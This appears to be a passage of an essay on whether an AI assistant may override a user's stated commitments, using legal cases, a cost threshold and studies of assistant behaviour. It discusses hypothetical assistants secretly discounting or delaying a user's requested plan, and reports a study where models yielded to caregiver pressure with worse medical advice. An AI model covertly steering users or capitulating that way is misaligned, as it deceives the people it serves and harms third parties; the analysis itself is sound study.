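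The Spectator (1984), reviewing Barker's book on the Church, reported that only 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and that 4% were full-time members two years later. *Psychological induction into the large-group*, a separate study of the Church's 21-day workshops, found a similar pattern, with 71% of participants leaving after the first two days and 9% eventually joining.

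Suppose 1,000 people attended Barker's workshops. About 100 would join for more than a week, and about 60 of those would no longer be full-time members two years later. A court that appointed a guardian for every new convert would mostly confine people who would have left anyway.

Opponents of the Church replied that 4% is a high success rate for a short workshop, especially since these converts gave up their jobs to become full-time missionaries. The figures also don't establish that those who stayed chose freely. A method that fails with most people might still overpower a few, and the people who joined in the workshop study had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late. Weak ties could have made them easier to control or given them a good reason to want a community. Still, the low rates are evidence against a general presumption that a member's commitment is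 not her own.

Letting the commitment stand also harmed members, who spent years raising money in return for little more than food and somewhere to sleep. Former members later gained a legal remedy that did not require anyone to override their commitments. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal, sued the Church over how it had recruited them. Lower courts had dismissed the suit as an intrusion on religious freedom. The Supreme Court of California reinstated it, reasoning that the constitution protects beliefs but not every way of recruiting people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. The judges could examine whether recruiters had lied without deciding whether the converts' faith was real, and the converts themselves had brought the complaint.

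A lawsuit comes too late to restore the years someone has lost. Soon after the Katz decision, Dick Anthony described a remedy that could come sooner. Members could choose to have counselling, with no ideological aim, about the new religions and their reasons for joining. This resembles the intermediate position and has the same weakness, because a member under tight control may be unable to accept the offer.

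### French schools and the headscarf

Unlike guardianship, which is decided person by person, a ban applies to everyone, including people whose commitment nobody has examined. In 1994, France's education minister, François Bayrou, issued an official circular asking state schools to prohibit "ostentatious" religious symbols. In 2004, parliament made the prohibition law. Both measures were aimed mainly at Muslim headscarves. Supporters argued that a "silent majority" of Muslim girls did not want to wear one but faced pressure from their families and neighbours. Opponents feared that girls who wanted to wear one would leave school.

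Three studies have tested these predictions by comparing the schooling of Muslim women and other women in France. Each compares the gap among women who were too old for the rule to affect them with the gap among women who were young enough. If nothing else changed the gap at the same time, that difference is the effect of the rule.

In *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, Abdelgadir and Fouka (2020) found that the 2004 law harmed Muslim girls' education. The share of Muslim women with no secondary qualification rose by 3.9 percentage points relative to other women; 19.1% of all women in the sample had none. Muslim girls dropped out more often, and those who stayed took longer to finish. In a separate survey, Muslim women who were of school age in 2004 reported more discrimination at school, but not in shops or on the street.

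Abdelgadir and Fouka also interviewed Muslim women in Paris. One of them, Nadia, had started wearing a headscarf at 13. Before the 2004 law, her school suspended her under its own rules and called in a government mediator. Her parents, worried about her education, also pressed her to take it off and eventually persuaded her, but by then she had fallen behind.

*Behind the Veil* (Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez, 2023) found the opposite for the 1994 circular. Among women born in 1971 to 1974, 49.1% of those with fathers from mainly Muslim countries had finished high school, compared with 62.5% of those with French fathers. For women born in 1987 to 1990, the gap had narrowed from 13.4 percentage points to 6.8. Most of the change came among girls who entered middle school around the time of the circular, and there was no similar change among boys. The paper's main estimates of the gain were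 7.2 to 7.8 points.

They explain both possible outcomes with a simple model. Let *e* be a girl's effort at school, *v* how closely she follows her parents' religious rules there, and *v*ₘₐₓ the most that the school allows. Her satisfaction is

*U*(*e*, *v*) = *u*(*e*) − ½*c*(*v* − *v*ₘₐₓ)² + *σev*

Here *u*(*e*) is her benefit from schooling alone, and *c* measures how heavily her parents penalise her for observing her religion less than the school permits. The sign of *σ* depends on the girl. If *σ* is positive, practising her religion at school makes school easier for her, so a ban, which lowers *v*ₘₐₓ, reduces her effort. If *σ* is negative, following religious rules in front of her classmates makes school harder, and a ban helps her because her parents can no longer blame her for doing what the school requires.

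A positive average effect would mean that the second group's total gains were larger than the first group's total losses. The girls in the first group would still be worse off, and a teacher couldn't use the average to tell which group a particular girl belonged to.

Montpetit (2026), in *Behind the Veil of Origin*, re-examined the 1994 circular using surveys that asked women their religion. The two earlier studies had mainly inferred it from where a woman's father came from. Montpetit compared women who said they were Muslim with other women and found that the circular had reduced Muslim women's high-school completion by about 11 percentage points. Affected Muslim women were also 12.3 percentage points more likely to report unfair treatment at school.

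| | Abdelgadir and Fouka | Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez | Montpetit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure studied | 2004 law | 1994 circular | 1994 circular |
| Who counts as Muslim | Father born in North Africa or the Middle East | Father a national, at birth, of a country in Africa or the Middle East | The woman says she is Muslim |
| First birth year affected | 1986 | 1980 | 1979 |
| Main result | 3.9 points more without any secondary qualification | 7.2 to 7.8 points more finishing high school | About 11 points fewer finishing high school |

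Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez reproduced the finding about the 2004 law exactly with the same surveys, from 2005 to 2012, but it disappeared when they added surveys up to 2019 or slightly moved the first affected birth year. They argue that most schools had already banned headscarves by 2004, so women born in 1985 and 1986 had spent their school years under nearly the same rules. Montpetit also found no clear effect of the law.

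The conflict over the 1994 circular is harder to explain, because two studies of the same rule, covering almost the same birth years, found opposite effects. Montpetit attributes this to misclassification, since the earlier study defined its group by the father's nationality. In his data, only 71% of the women whose fathers were African nationals were Muslim, and about a quarter were atheists. When he defined the group the same way, he found a small rise of 1.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

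Misclassification does not seem to be the whole explanation. If 71 of every 100 women in that group were Muslim and their completion rate fell by 11 points, the rate for the other 29 would have to rise by about 32 points for the whole group to rise by 1.6. It is hard to see why a headscarf rule would help them so much. The timing of the surveys may also matter, because they recorded the women's religion at least 14 years after the circular. If girls who did well at school were more likely to stop calling themselves Muslim after the ban, those who still called themselves Muslim would look less educated even if the ban had harmed nobody's schooling.

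Montpetit's result is also less certain than its size suggests. He compares only a few religious groups, so ordinary significance tests overstate the certainty of the result. With a correction for this, a result as large as his main estimate would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or about 12% when he also controls for the women's family circumstances at age 15.

The average effect on schooling is therefore unsettled. The evidence that the bans made Muslim girls feel unwelcome at school is more consistent, although it comes from the same series of surveys. None of the three studies could identify which girls wore a headscarf under pressure, so none measured how the ban affected the girls it was supposed to free.

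If a headscarf ban does help those girls, it does so openly, so a girl can tell her parents that the school forbids the headscarf and they can check. An assistant that secretly discounted the engineer's plan would give her no such excuse. If it openly refused to write her resignation letter, she might have one, but her father could write the letter himself.

### Protecting women from their own choices

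In 2010, France banned face coverings in all public places. A French Muslim woman who sometimes wore a full-face veil, and said that nobody made her, challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights in S.A.S. v. France (2014).

The law also made it a crime to force someone to cover her face. The government argued that this offence alone was not enough, because women might hesitate to report the people who coerced them and coercion could be "diffuse". S.A.S. replied that this reasoning ignored women who had chosen the veil, and that the law punished the women it was supposed to protect.

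Researchers at Ghent University told the court about interviews with 27 women in Belgium who wore or had worn the veil. These interviews and similar studies in France and the Netherlands contradicted the assumption that most such women were coerced. The researchers said that after the bans, the women went out less and faced more aggression. The French government objected that the interviewers had found participants through other participants, which tends to produce a sample of people who agree. The objection is fair, since a woman whose family keeps her at home is unlikely to appear in such a sample, but it doesn't show that most of these women were coerced.

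The court rejected gender equality as a reason for the ban. It explained that a state cannot invoke equality to ban a practice that women such as the applicant defend, because the state could then protect people "from the exercise of their own fundamental rights and freedoms" (quoted in Strasbourg Observers, 2014). Yeginsu and Elliott point out that this was a change, since the court had earlier found the headscarf hard to reconcile with equality.

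The court rejected the claim to know what women really wanted, much as Berlin objected to coercing people in the name of their real selves. S.A.S. still lost, because the court upheld the veil ban on the ground that showing one's face is part of "living together" in society. A developer could leave users similarly unprotected by forbidding an assistant to speculate about their authentic values while allowing it to steer them for some other reason, such as their wellbeing.

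The Open Society Justice Initiative's *S.A.S. v. France* reports that the authorities used France's face-covering law overwhelmingly against women, and that there had been only one conviction for forcing someone to cover her face. Police can see a veil more easily than a threat made at home.

### A refusal of blood

English courts have sometimes set aside a person's stated wishes with better reason. In 1992, a 20-year-old woman known as T went into hospital after a car accident, 34 weeks pregnant. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, and Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, but T had not joined the faith. After spending time alone with her mother, T told staff she did not want a transfusion. Staff reassured her that there were alternatives, and she signed a refusal form that nobody had properly explained. Her baby was stillborn, and she became critically ill and could no longer communicate.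 Her father and her boyfriend asked a court to allow the transfusion.

In *Re T*, the Court of Appeal held that doctors could give the patient, T, blood. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, said that a capable adult may refuse treatment for rational reasons, irrational ones or none, even if she will die. Other people may try hard to persuade her, and her refusal fails only if their persuasion has overborne her will, so that she is speaking to satisfy someone else or to get some peace rather than deciding for herself.

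To apply the test, a court considers the patient's condition, because someone who is tired, in pain or drugged is less able to resist persuasion. It also considers who is persuading her, because a parent or spouse can exert more pressure than a stranger, especially with a religious argument. T was very ill, and her refusals followed time alone with her mother. She also lacked accurate information about the possible consequences of refusing. The judges did not need a general view of Jehovah's Witnesses to decide the case, and they would have had to respect the same refusal if a well-informed adult had made it freely.

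The case still shows how uncertain such judgments are. The trial judge had not found the mother's influence strong enough to undo the refusal, but allowed treatment because T had not been thinking of an emergency like this one. Perhaps no one would have questioned T's will if her father had talked her into accepting blood. A test that mentions religious persuasion needs the check for content-neutral signs described earlier, or it may apply mainly to unpopular faiths.

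If the court had wrongly respected the refusal, T might have died of a decision that was not hers, but if it had wrongly set the refusal aside, doctors would have violated a real conviction with a transfusion that could not be undone. The court could not ask her, and waiting would have had the same effect as respecting the refusal. The engineer is awake, has time and can answer questions, so an assistant can't appeal to the urgency that helped to justify the decision about T.

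### When "yes" to a marriage is not final

Forced-marriage law deals with a problem closer to the engineer's, because a frightened daughter may tell officials that she is happy to marry. In England and Wales, the Forced Marriage (Civil Protection) Act 2007 lets family courts issue orders protecting someone from a marriage she has not freely and fully consented to. Force includes threats and psychological pressure as well as violence. A local authority can apply for an order even if she has not asked for help, and a friend can with the court's permission.

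A judge may act before hearing from the family if waiting would be dangerous, but must then give them a chance to reply. The order can forbid relatives to take the woman abroad or require them to hand over her passport, and breaking it is a crime. The court must consider her wishes and feelings, but her "yes" does not settle the matter, since she may have been pressured into saying it.

The law does not treat arranged marriage as forced marriage. A woman may let her parents choose her husband, as some of the women Narayan knew did, and the court cannot object to the custom. The applicant needs evidence, such as threats, a confiscated phone or a one-way ticket, that particular people are forcing this woman to marry.

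The hardest cases involve a capable adult who does not want protection from forced marriage. In *Re K* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a judge could still make an order, but must first establish the facts and then weigh the danger against the intrusion on the person's life. It said that a travel ban should have no end date only in the most exceptional case. A woman who is wrongly banned from travelling loses that freedom for a time and can ask the court to change or end the order, whereas one who is wrongly left unprotected may end up married and in another country, with no practical way to leave.

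The British government's Forced Marriage Unit gave advice or support in 302 cases of possible forced marriage or female genital mutilation in 2022, and about 78% of the people concerned were female. These are requests for help, not confirmed forced marriages, and they exclude women who never reach the unit. The figures show that the problem is real, but they can't be used to estimate how often someone who says yes to a marriage doesn't mean it.

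### What an assistant could copy

The most defensible interventions relied on evidence about a particular relationship. The court in *Re T* examined what had happened between a mother and her daughter, while the experts in the Katz case treated an intense religious life as a sign of control. An assistant can draw the same distinction fairly well by considering the father's threat and not the engineer's strict community. But a court would treat one undated remark about a threat only as a reason to begin an inquiry.

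An assistant cannot hold the inquiry because it has no power to summon the father and would have no reliable way to judge his answers. Asking the engineer at least gives the person affected a chance to reply, but it falls well short of a hearing because the assistant would be judging its own suspicion. Letting her father join the conversation would add his side but might also expose her to him.

A time limit is much easier to copy. Once the engineer has explained the threat, the assistant can drop the matter, and developers can keep an old suspicion from affecting all her later conversations. The limit has to end the suspicion itself. An assistant that apologised for its doubts but kept ranking engineering jobs above her other requests would still be acting on those doubts.

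People need to know about an override before they can try to reverse it. K could apply to the court because she knew that an order stopped her travelling, but the engineer cannot contest a change she has not noticed. Even if she notices that the assistant delayed her letter, the effect may be hard to reverse once the date for giving notice has passed.

Another advantage of forced-marriage orders is that they restrain the people applying the pressure, whereas an assistant can influence only the woman talking to it. A judge can order a father to return his daughter's passport, and the police can arrest him if he refuses. If the woman tells an assistant that she is afraid of her father, it can explain how such orders work and help her contact someone who can apply for one, provided that he is not monitoring the conversation.

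## Which mistake should the default risk?

The engineer's assistant has to answer her now, whereas a court can adjourn a case until it has more evidence. Any answer risks either overriding a commitment that is her own or entrenching one that is not. The assistant's default determines which risk it takes when the evidence is poor.

### Deriving a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a person's stated commitment is the product of coercion. Let *O* be the cost of overriding a commitment that is really hers, and *E* the cost of deferring to a coerced one. Overriding is a mistake only if she chose freely, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*O*. Deferring is a mistake only if she did not, so its expected cost is *pE*. Overriding is the cheaper risk when

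*pE* > (1 − *p*)*O*

which is the same as

*p* > *O*/(*O* + *E*)

If wrongly overriding someone is four times as bad as wrongly deferring to them (*O* = 4, *E* = 1), an assistant should override only when it is more than 80% sure of coercion. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. By the same reasoning, his ratio would put the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 91%.

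The threshold depends only on the ratio of *O* to *E*, so *O* = 16 and *E* = 4 also give 80%. On that scale, asking the engineer a private, open question might do 1 unit of harm if she chose freely and finds it irritating, while not asking might do 4 units if she is under coercion. The threshold for asking is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Suppose the remark about her father's threat leaves the assistant 30% suspicious. That is enough to justify the question, but not nearly enough to justify replacing her resignation letter. If she answers that the threat concerned her choice of husband, and the assistant's suspicion falls to 10%, a second question could be expected to do more harm than good.

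An assistant needs less justification to ask a question, mainly because a question's effects are easy to reverse. If the engineer finds the question pointless, she can say so and still get her letter. If the assistant instead sends her employer a request for unpaid leave, she has to explain it to her manager and may miss the date for giving notice. Deferring to her also does less harm when the effects are reversible. A draft resignation letter commits her to nothing, so an assistant that wrongly drafts one does little damage. An agent with access to her email could send the letter, which is a good reason for it to confirm with her first.

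American law requires strong evidence for one kind of override, involuntary commitment to a mental hospital. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), as summarised by Justia, a mother petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely. The Texas Supreme Court had accepted proof that the case for committing him was more likely right than wrong, but the US Supreme Court required the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. Confinement is far worse than an altered letter, but the son at least had a jury to hear his side.

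The formula assumes that overriding a coerced person's statement prevents all the harm of coercion (*E* = 1). *Burden of Proof*, an article on legal standards of evidence, makes a comparison with medicine, where a doctor deciding whether to treat should consider both how much the treatment helps people who have the illness and how much it harms people who do not. If an override prevents only half the harm of coercion, *E* falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 89%. If it makes things worse, for instance by provoking her father, no degree of certainty that she is being coerced can justify it.

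The same correction applies to questions. If only half of coerced people would give a useful answer, the possible saving falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold for asking rises to 33%, just above the 30% probability the assistant assigns to coercion. None of the studies of assistants described so far measured how often such a question helps.

A threshold of 80% also does not guarantee four wrongful deferences for each wrongful override. Suppose an assistant has weak evidence about 900 users, 5% of whom are coerced, and strong evidence about 100 others, 90% of whom are. It would override only the second group, wrongly overriding 10 people and wrongly deferring to 45. If it had no strong evidence about anyone, it would override nobody and wrongly defer to every coerced user. The number of each mistake depends on how good the evidence is and how common coercion is, as well as on the threshold.

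### Who sets the costs, and whether respect has a price

The ratio of 4 to 1 largely determines the result. A developer who thinks it four times worse to leave a woman trapped at home than to steer a contented one towards a job would set *O* = 1 and *E* = 4. The threshold for overriding would be 20%, so the assistant's 30% suspicion would be enough. The developer might reason that a woman wrongly steered into work has lost little, since she still has a salary. The engineer might reply that she has lost her vocation. Their disagreement about what makes a good life is now contained in the values of *O* and *E*, where users are less likely to notice it.

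Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing (individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions) and who is accountable if a system repeatedly disadvantages certain groups. They leave both questions open. An assistant could ask each user how bad she would find each mistake, but a coerced user could not answer freely either.

Some people would refuse to assign respect any numerical value. Suppose 81 of 100 women are under coercion and an assistant cannot tell which. With *O* = 4 and *E* = 1, overriding all of them wrongs the 19 free women, for a total harm of 76, and spares the others a total harm of 81. Overriding therefore does less harm overall, but each of the 19 can object that nobody may take her decision away to help someone else. Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty supports her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*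 cites similar criticism, by Allen and by Harcourt, of cost-benefit analysis in the justice system.

A defender of the calculation can reply that every rule implicitly weighs one mistake against the other. An assistant that refuses to override even when it is 99% sure of coercion acts as though a wrongful override were at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful deference. This answers anyone who thinks a strict rule does no harm, but not someone who accepts that it does and denies that preventing that harm can justify wronging the 19. One compromise is to forbid covert overrides regardless of the calculation, and to use the calculation only for steps that leave the decision with the user.

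### When the assistant's picture of her is incomplete

The assistant also has to estimate *p*, and it may be more confident than it should be. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled this problem mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. A robot observes her orders, infers what she wants, and decides each time whether to obey. They prove that if the robot's model of her is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does better whenever she is less than perfectly rational, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

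The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something its owner cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked such features disobeyed too often, and their owners could have been better off with blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than blindly obedient ones. An assistant that considers the engineer's salary, status and free time but not her religious duty will tend to judge her resignation a mistake. This is a realistic worry because language models rarely mention religion unprompted.

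Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey its first ten orders while checking how often it would have followed an order based only on what it inferred from that order. A robot with a sound model would nearly always have done so. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but should err towards obedience in the meantime.

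The model assumes that the robot's orders come from the person it serves and that her mistakes are random. If her father threatened her into giving certain orders, a robot that learned from them would mistake his wishes for hers. The argument for erring towards obedience is therefore strong when the assistant misunderstands someone who is speaking freely, but much weaker when someone else controls what she says.

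### One error, repeated

Human advisers misjudge people too, but they do not all make the same mistake. Suppose the engineer consults three people who each have a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that she does not mean what she says. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If she instead asks one assistant with the same error rate three times, and its error comes from its training, the chance that it is wrong every time stays close to 20%. Switching to another company's assistant may not help much, since all 20 models in the study of religious conversion leaned the same way on Catholics and on Jehovah's Witnesses.

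Such errors are also likely to fall on the same groups each time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what happens when developers build one set of values into everyone's assistant. In their model, the shared values drew distinct subcultures towards a common centre, even when people had little influence on one another. Tomašev and colleagues also cite Santurkar and colleagues' finding that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and away from those of older and religious adults. The threshold formula gives the same total for a thousand wrongful overrides whether they are scattered across a country or concentrated in one small church, though the church's members would have reason to think the two cases differ.

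When an AI wrongly overrides someone's commitments, that person may never find out. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers users' motivations from their activity, warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgments behind them. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes, but this would help only users who examine the proposals critically, and many do not. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. It also describes research in India in which users often treated AI judgments as correct regardless of the stakes.

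Wrongful deference repeats in the same way. An assistant that never asks about threats will fail to ask in every household where there is one, and the harm will fall on the same kind of person each time. This mistake is at least as hard to see, because a coerced woman may thank the assistant. Developers who relied on complaints would probably hear most from users who were acting freely and found the questions needless, and least from the people their assistant had helped to trap. Over time, those complaints would push developers to make the assistant ask less, whether or not the questions were worthwhile.

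### How deference can lock people in

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for AI systems that behave like people, says these systems should avoid being used for coercion and should keep a coerced user's options visible where possible.

Deference may also hold back people whom nobody is coercing. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, published a model of this in July 2026. Let *V* be what a user values, *M* her assistant's record of what she values, and *S* the values that suit current social conditions. At each step, the assistant moves its record a fraction *λ* of the way towards her present values:

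*M*(next) = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

Meanwhile, the assistant draws her towards its record with strength *α*, and experience draws her towards *S* with strength *w*. The full simulation adds the influence of friends and some random exploration. In the simplest version, *S* changes at a steady speed *v*, and the user ends up behind it by

*v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

With the default settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), she lags by 40*v*. She would lag by 20*v* without the assistant's influence and by 120*v* if *α* were 0.5. The assistant increases her lag because its record is always somewhat out of date.

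She may not notice, because in the model people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions, a population with weak AI influence soon recovered, while one with strong influence stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

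If the engineer began to doubt her plan, an assistant that had recorded that she wants to stop work could draw her back to it with every budget it wrote. But an assistant that discounts her new plan because she used to search for engineering jobs is also holding her to an old record, so the model does not simply support second-guessing what she says. The assistant should give what she says now more weight than what it has stored, which could protect a new commitment as well as a new doubt.

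One remedy in the model is to update the record faster. Another is to weaken the assistant's influence when a user's values are far from *S*, but that requires knowing *S*. The model assumes that people's values should move toward those of their social environment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, because holding on to older values could protect people when a society turns against human rights. The engineer's remaining ambition counts as a failure to adapt if *S* stands for her religious community, but her faith counts as one if *S* stands for the secular city around her. The results come from equations and simulated people who all have assistants, so they show how lock-in could happen but not how common it is.

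Kanwal and Tran, whose paper also appeared in July 2026, propose limits on how far an assistant may change a person. They compare her expected preferences with the assistant, *θ*(*t*), with those she would have under some baseline, *θ*₀(*t*), such as minimal intervention. If *d* measures the distance between the two, the assistant must satisfy

Σ *d*(*θ*(*t*), *θ*₀(*t*)) ≤ *B*

where *B* is a fixed budget for its total influence, and a second limit applies at each step. Another of their five constraints requires a system to do more to preserve a person's future options the less certain it is about what she wants. The other three concern conflict among her own preferences, whether she endorses the outcome later, and factual errors in her beliefs.

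The constraint about future options supports the lower bar for reversible steps. It would favour telling the engineer how to keep her professional registration over guessing whether she will want it. But the proposal assumes that a developer can estimate someone's preferences and forecast how those preferences would have developed without the assistant. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination, and that protecting someone's agency may then require intervention. People disagree about whether the engineer's preferences encode such harm, so the limit on influence cannot settle her case.

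### Caregivers who press for a worse treatment

A careful default is of little use if the assistant abandons it when a user insists. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with simulated caregivers who wanted a worse treatment than clinical guidance supported. Its 450 cases were split equally among older people, children and animals. The researchers kept the patient's condition the same and varied whether the caregiver asked for the worse treatment and which of five speaking styles she used. In one style she appealed to her beliefs about responsible care, and the others included practical constraints and emotional pressure.

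Each conversation lasted up to five rounds. The researchers took the cases where a model had answered a neutral question appropriately and counted how often it had given inappropriate advice by the fifth round.

| Model | Neutral follow-up | Style only | Worse treatment requested | Request and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% |
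| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% | 83.3% |

The style columns average all five styles, so they do not isolate the effect of appealing to values. Repeating the request had a large effect, whereas style alone had little. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 advised against an acid-suppressing drug for a healthy baby who often spat up. When the parent said again that the drug was the only option she could manage, the model offered to prescribe it but still explained why it was a poor choice.

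A model judged the replies, and it may have overstated the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 30 matched pairs of conversations. Requests raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points in the model's ratings, but by 20.0 and 16.7 in the trainees' ratings, with margins of error that reached or crossed zero. Part of that gap arose because the model had already passed all the neutral conversations in the sample.

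The study bears only partly on the engineer's case because when a caregiver gets her way, a child, a parent or an animal suffers the consequences. Her values give her much less authority over them than the engineer has over her own job. Mishra and colleagues came closer with 112 cases in which an older patient could have made the request herself. Requests for the worse treatment raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when they came from the patient and by 33.4 when they came from her adult child. Even these cases differ from the engineer's, because clinical guidance establishes which treatment is worse, and no such guidance exists for leaving a career.

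It is also worrying that the models responded much the same to the patient, who would live with the decision, and to her child speaking for her. When a caregiver pressed for the worse treatment, the models asked about the patient's own wishes, or advised checking them, in 12.6% of the replies where their advice first became inappropriate. They did so in 17.5% of final replies in conversations where their advice stayed appropriate. If an assistant behaved this way with the engineer's family, her father might get the plan he wanted just by asking again.

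Instructions help somewhat. In the cases about children, the researchers told the models that their advice should mainly benefit the patient. When caregivers combined a request with one of the styles, this instruction reduced failures from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's written rule may therefore describe an assistant's behaviour much better in the first reply than in the fifth.

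### Four defaults compared

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how models respond to vulnerable users, observes that overriding people's requests erodes their trust, while uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care. It adds that developers have left the strategies between these extremes largely unspecified. Four candidate strategies cover most of that range.

| Default | What the engineer gets | What it does badly |
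|---|---|---|
| Always defer | Her letter, without comment | Serves whoever controls her or her account |
| Defer unless there is specific evidence of coercion | Her letter and a question, because the threat is on record | Misses people who leave no evidence |
| Ask when the stakes are high | Her letter and a question, even with no threat on record | Questions many people who chose freely |
| Let users set the rule in advance | Whatever she chose earlier | Fails people who never chose, or whose choice someone else made |

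Always deferring has the advantages of being predictable, requiring no theory of the user, and treating a convert and a campaigner alike. Of the four defaults, it is the best for people who chose their commitments freely but the worst for people who did not.

Waiting for specific evidence limits needless questions, but it makes the assistant's care depend on what a user happens to mention. Two women with equally controlling fathers would get different treatment because only one had complained about hers. Users might also learn to keep quiet. *Adaptive Capitulation* cites research in which overly restrictive responses led people to disengage or find ways around them. A woman who has been asked one unwelcome question about her father may not mention him again.

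If the assistant asks whenever the stakes are high, nobody has to reveal a threat first. The question can also be neutral, such as "What matters most to you here?", which Sharma and colleagues list among the ways an assistant can return a decision to the user. But the assistant would question many people who don't need it. Suppose 2% of those who want help leaving a job are being coerced. Of every 100 questions, 98 would go to people who chose freely, doing 98 units of harm, while the other 2 could prevent at most 8. The rule does more good than harm only if a needless question does less than about 0.08 units of harm instead of 1. A line in the plan about savings might do that little harm, but a question about her motives would do more.

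Users consent most clearly to a rule they set themselves in advance. A woman could ask for a warning before any step that would leave her dependent on someone else, and an assistant that gave it would be following her instructions. But many people never change a setting, so the developer's default would still apply in most conversations. Those who do choose have to foresee pressure they may not yet have experienced, and a controlling relative could choose the setting for them.

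Developers could combine these rules. For example, the assistant could defer unless it has specific evidence against doing so, ask a question when it does, and let users request more or fewer questions. Given the harms assumed here, that combination suits the engineer better than any single rule. Its fairness depends on whether the assistant takes the same evidence just as seriously when it approves of the user's commitment.

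### A matched-commitment test

Researchers could check this by keeping the evidence of pressure the same and changing only the commitment. In every version, a 27-year-old engineer asks for a plan to leave her job, and an earlier message records that her father threatened to cut her off unless she left. She might be leaving to keep a religious household, campaign full time for a left-wing or a right-wing party, or join a secular commune. Each choice should cost her the same salary and be equally hard to reverse, or the assistant would have a good reason to treat them differently.

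Mishra and colleagues found that advice can deteriorate over five rounds of neutral conversation, even when nobody asks for anything worse, so the test needs control versions with ordinary follow-up questions. It should also run for several rounds, as theirs did, with the user explaining the threat in the second and repeating her request in the third. A single reply would not show whether the assistant accepts her explanation or keeps doubting her.

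Researchers should score things they can count, such as whether the reply includes the resignation letter, how much of the plan covers options she did not request, and whether the assistant asks about her father again after she has answered. A model that grades replies for "respect" may share the bias under test. When testing an agent, they should compare the options it found with those it showed her.

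Researchers need many conversations to detect a small difference. If an assistant questioned 30% of the campaigners and 40% of the religious women, they would need about 360 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. The conversations should cover many different cases, since repeating one story hundreds of times would show only how the assistant handles that story.

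An assistant that overrode everybody would pass a test of equal treatment, and so would one that ignored every threat. Researchers should also run the comparison proposed earlier, which keeps the commitment the same and changes only the history behind it. A good assistant would ask much more often when there was a threat, and about equally often whatever the woman was leaving her job to do.
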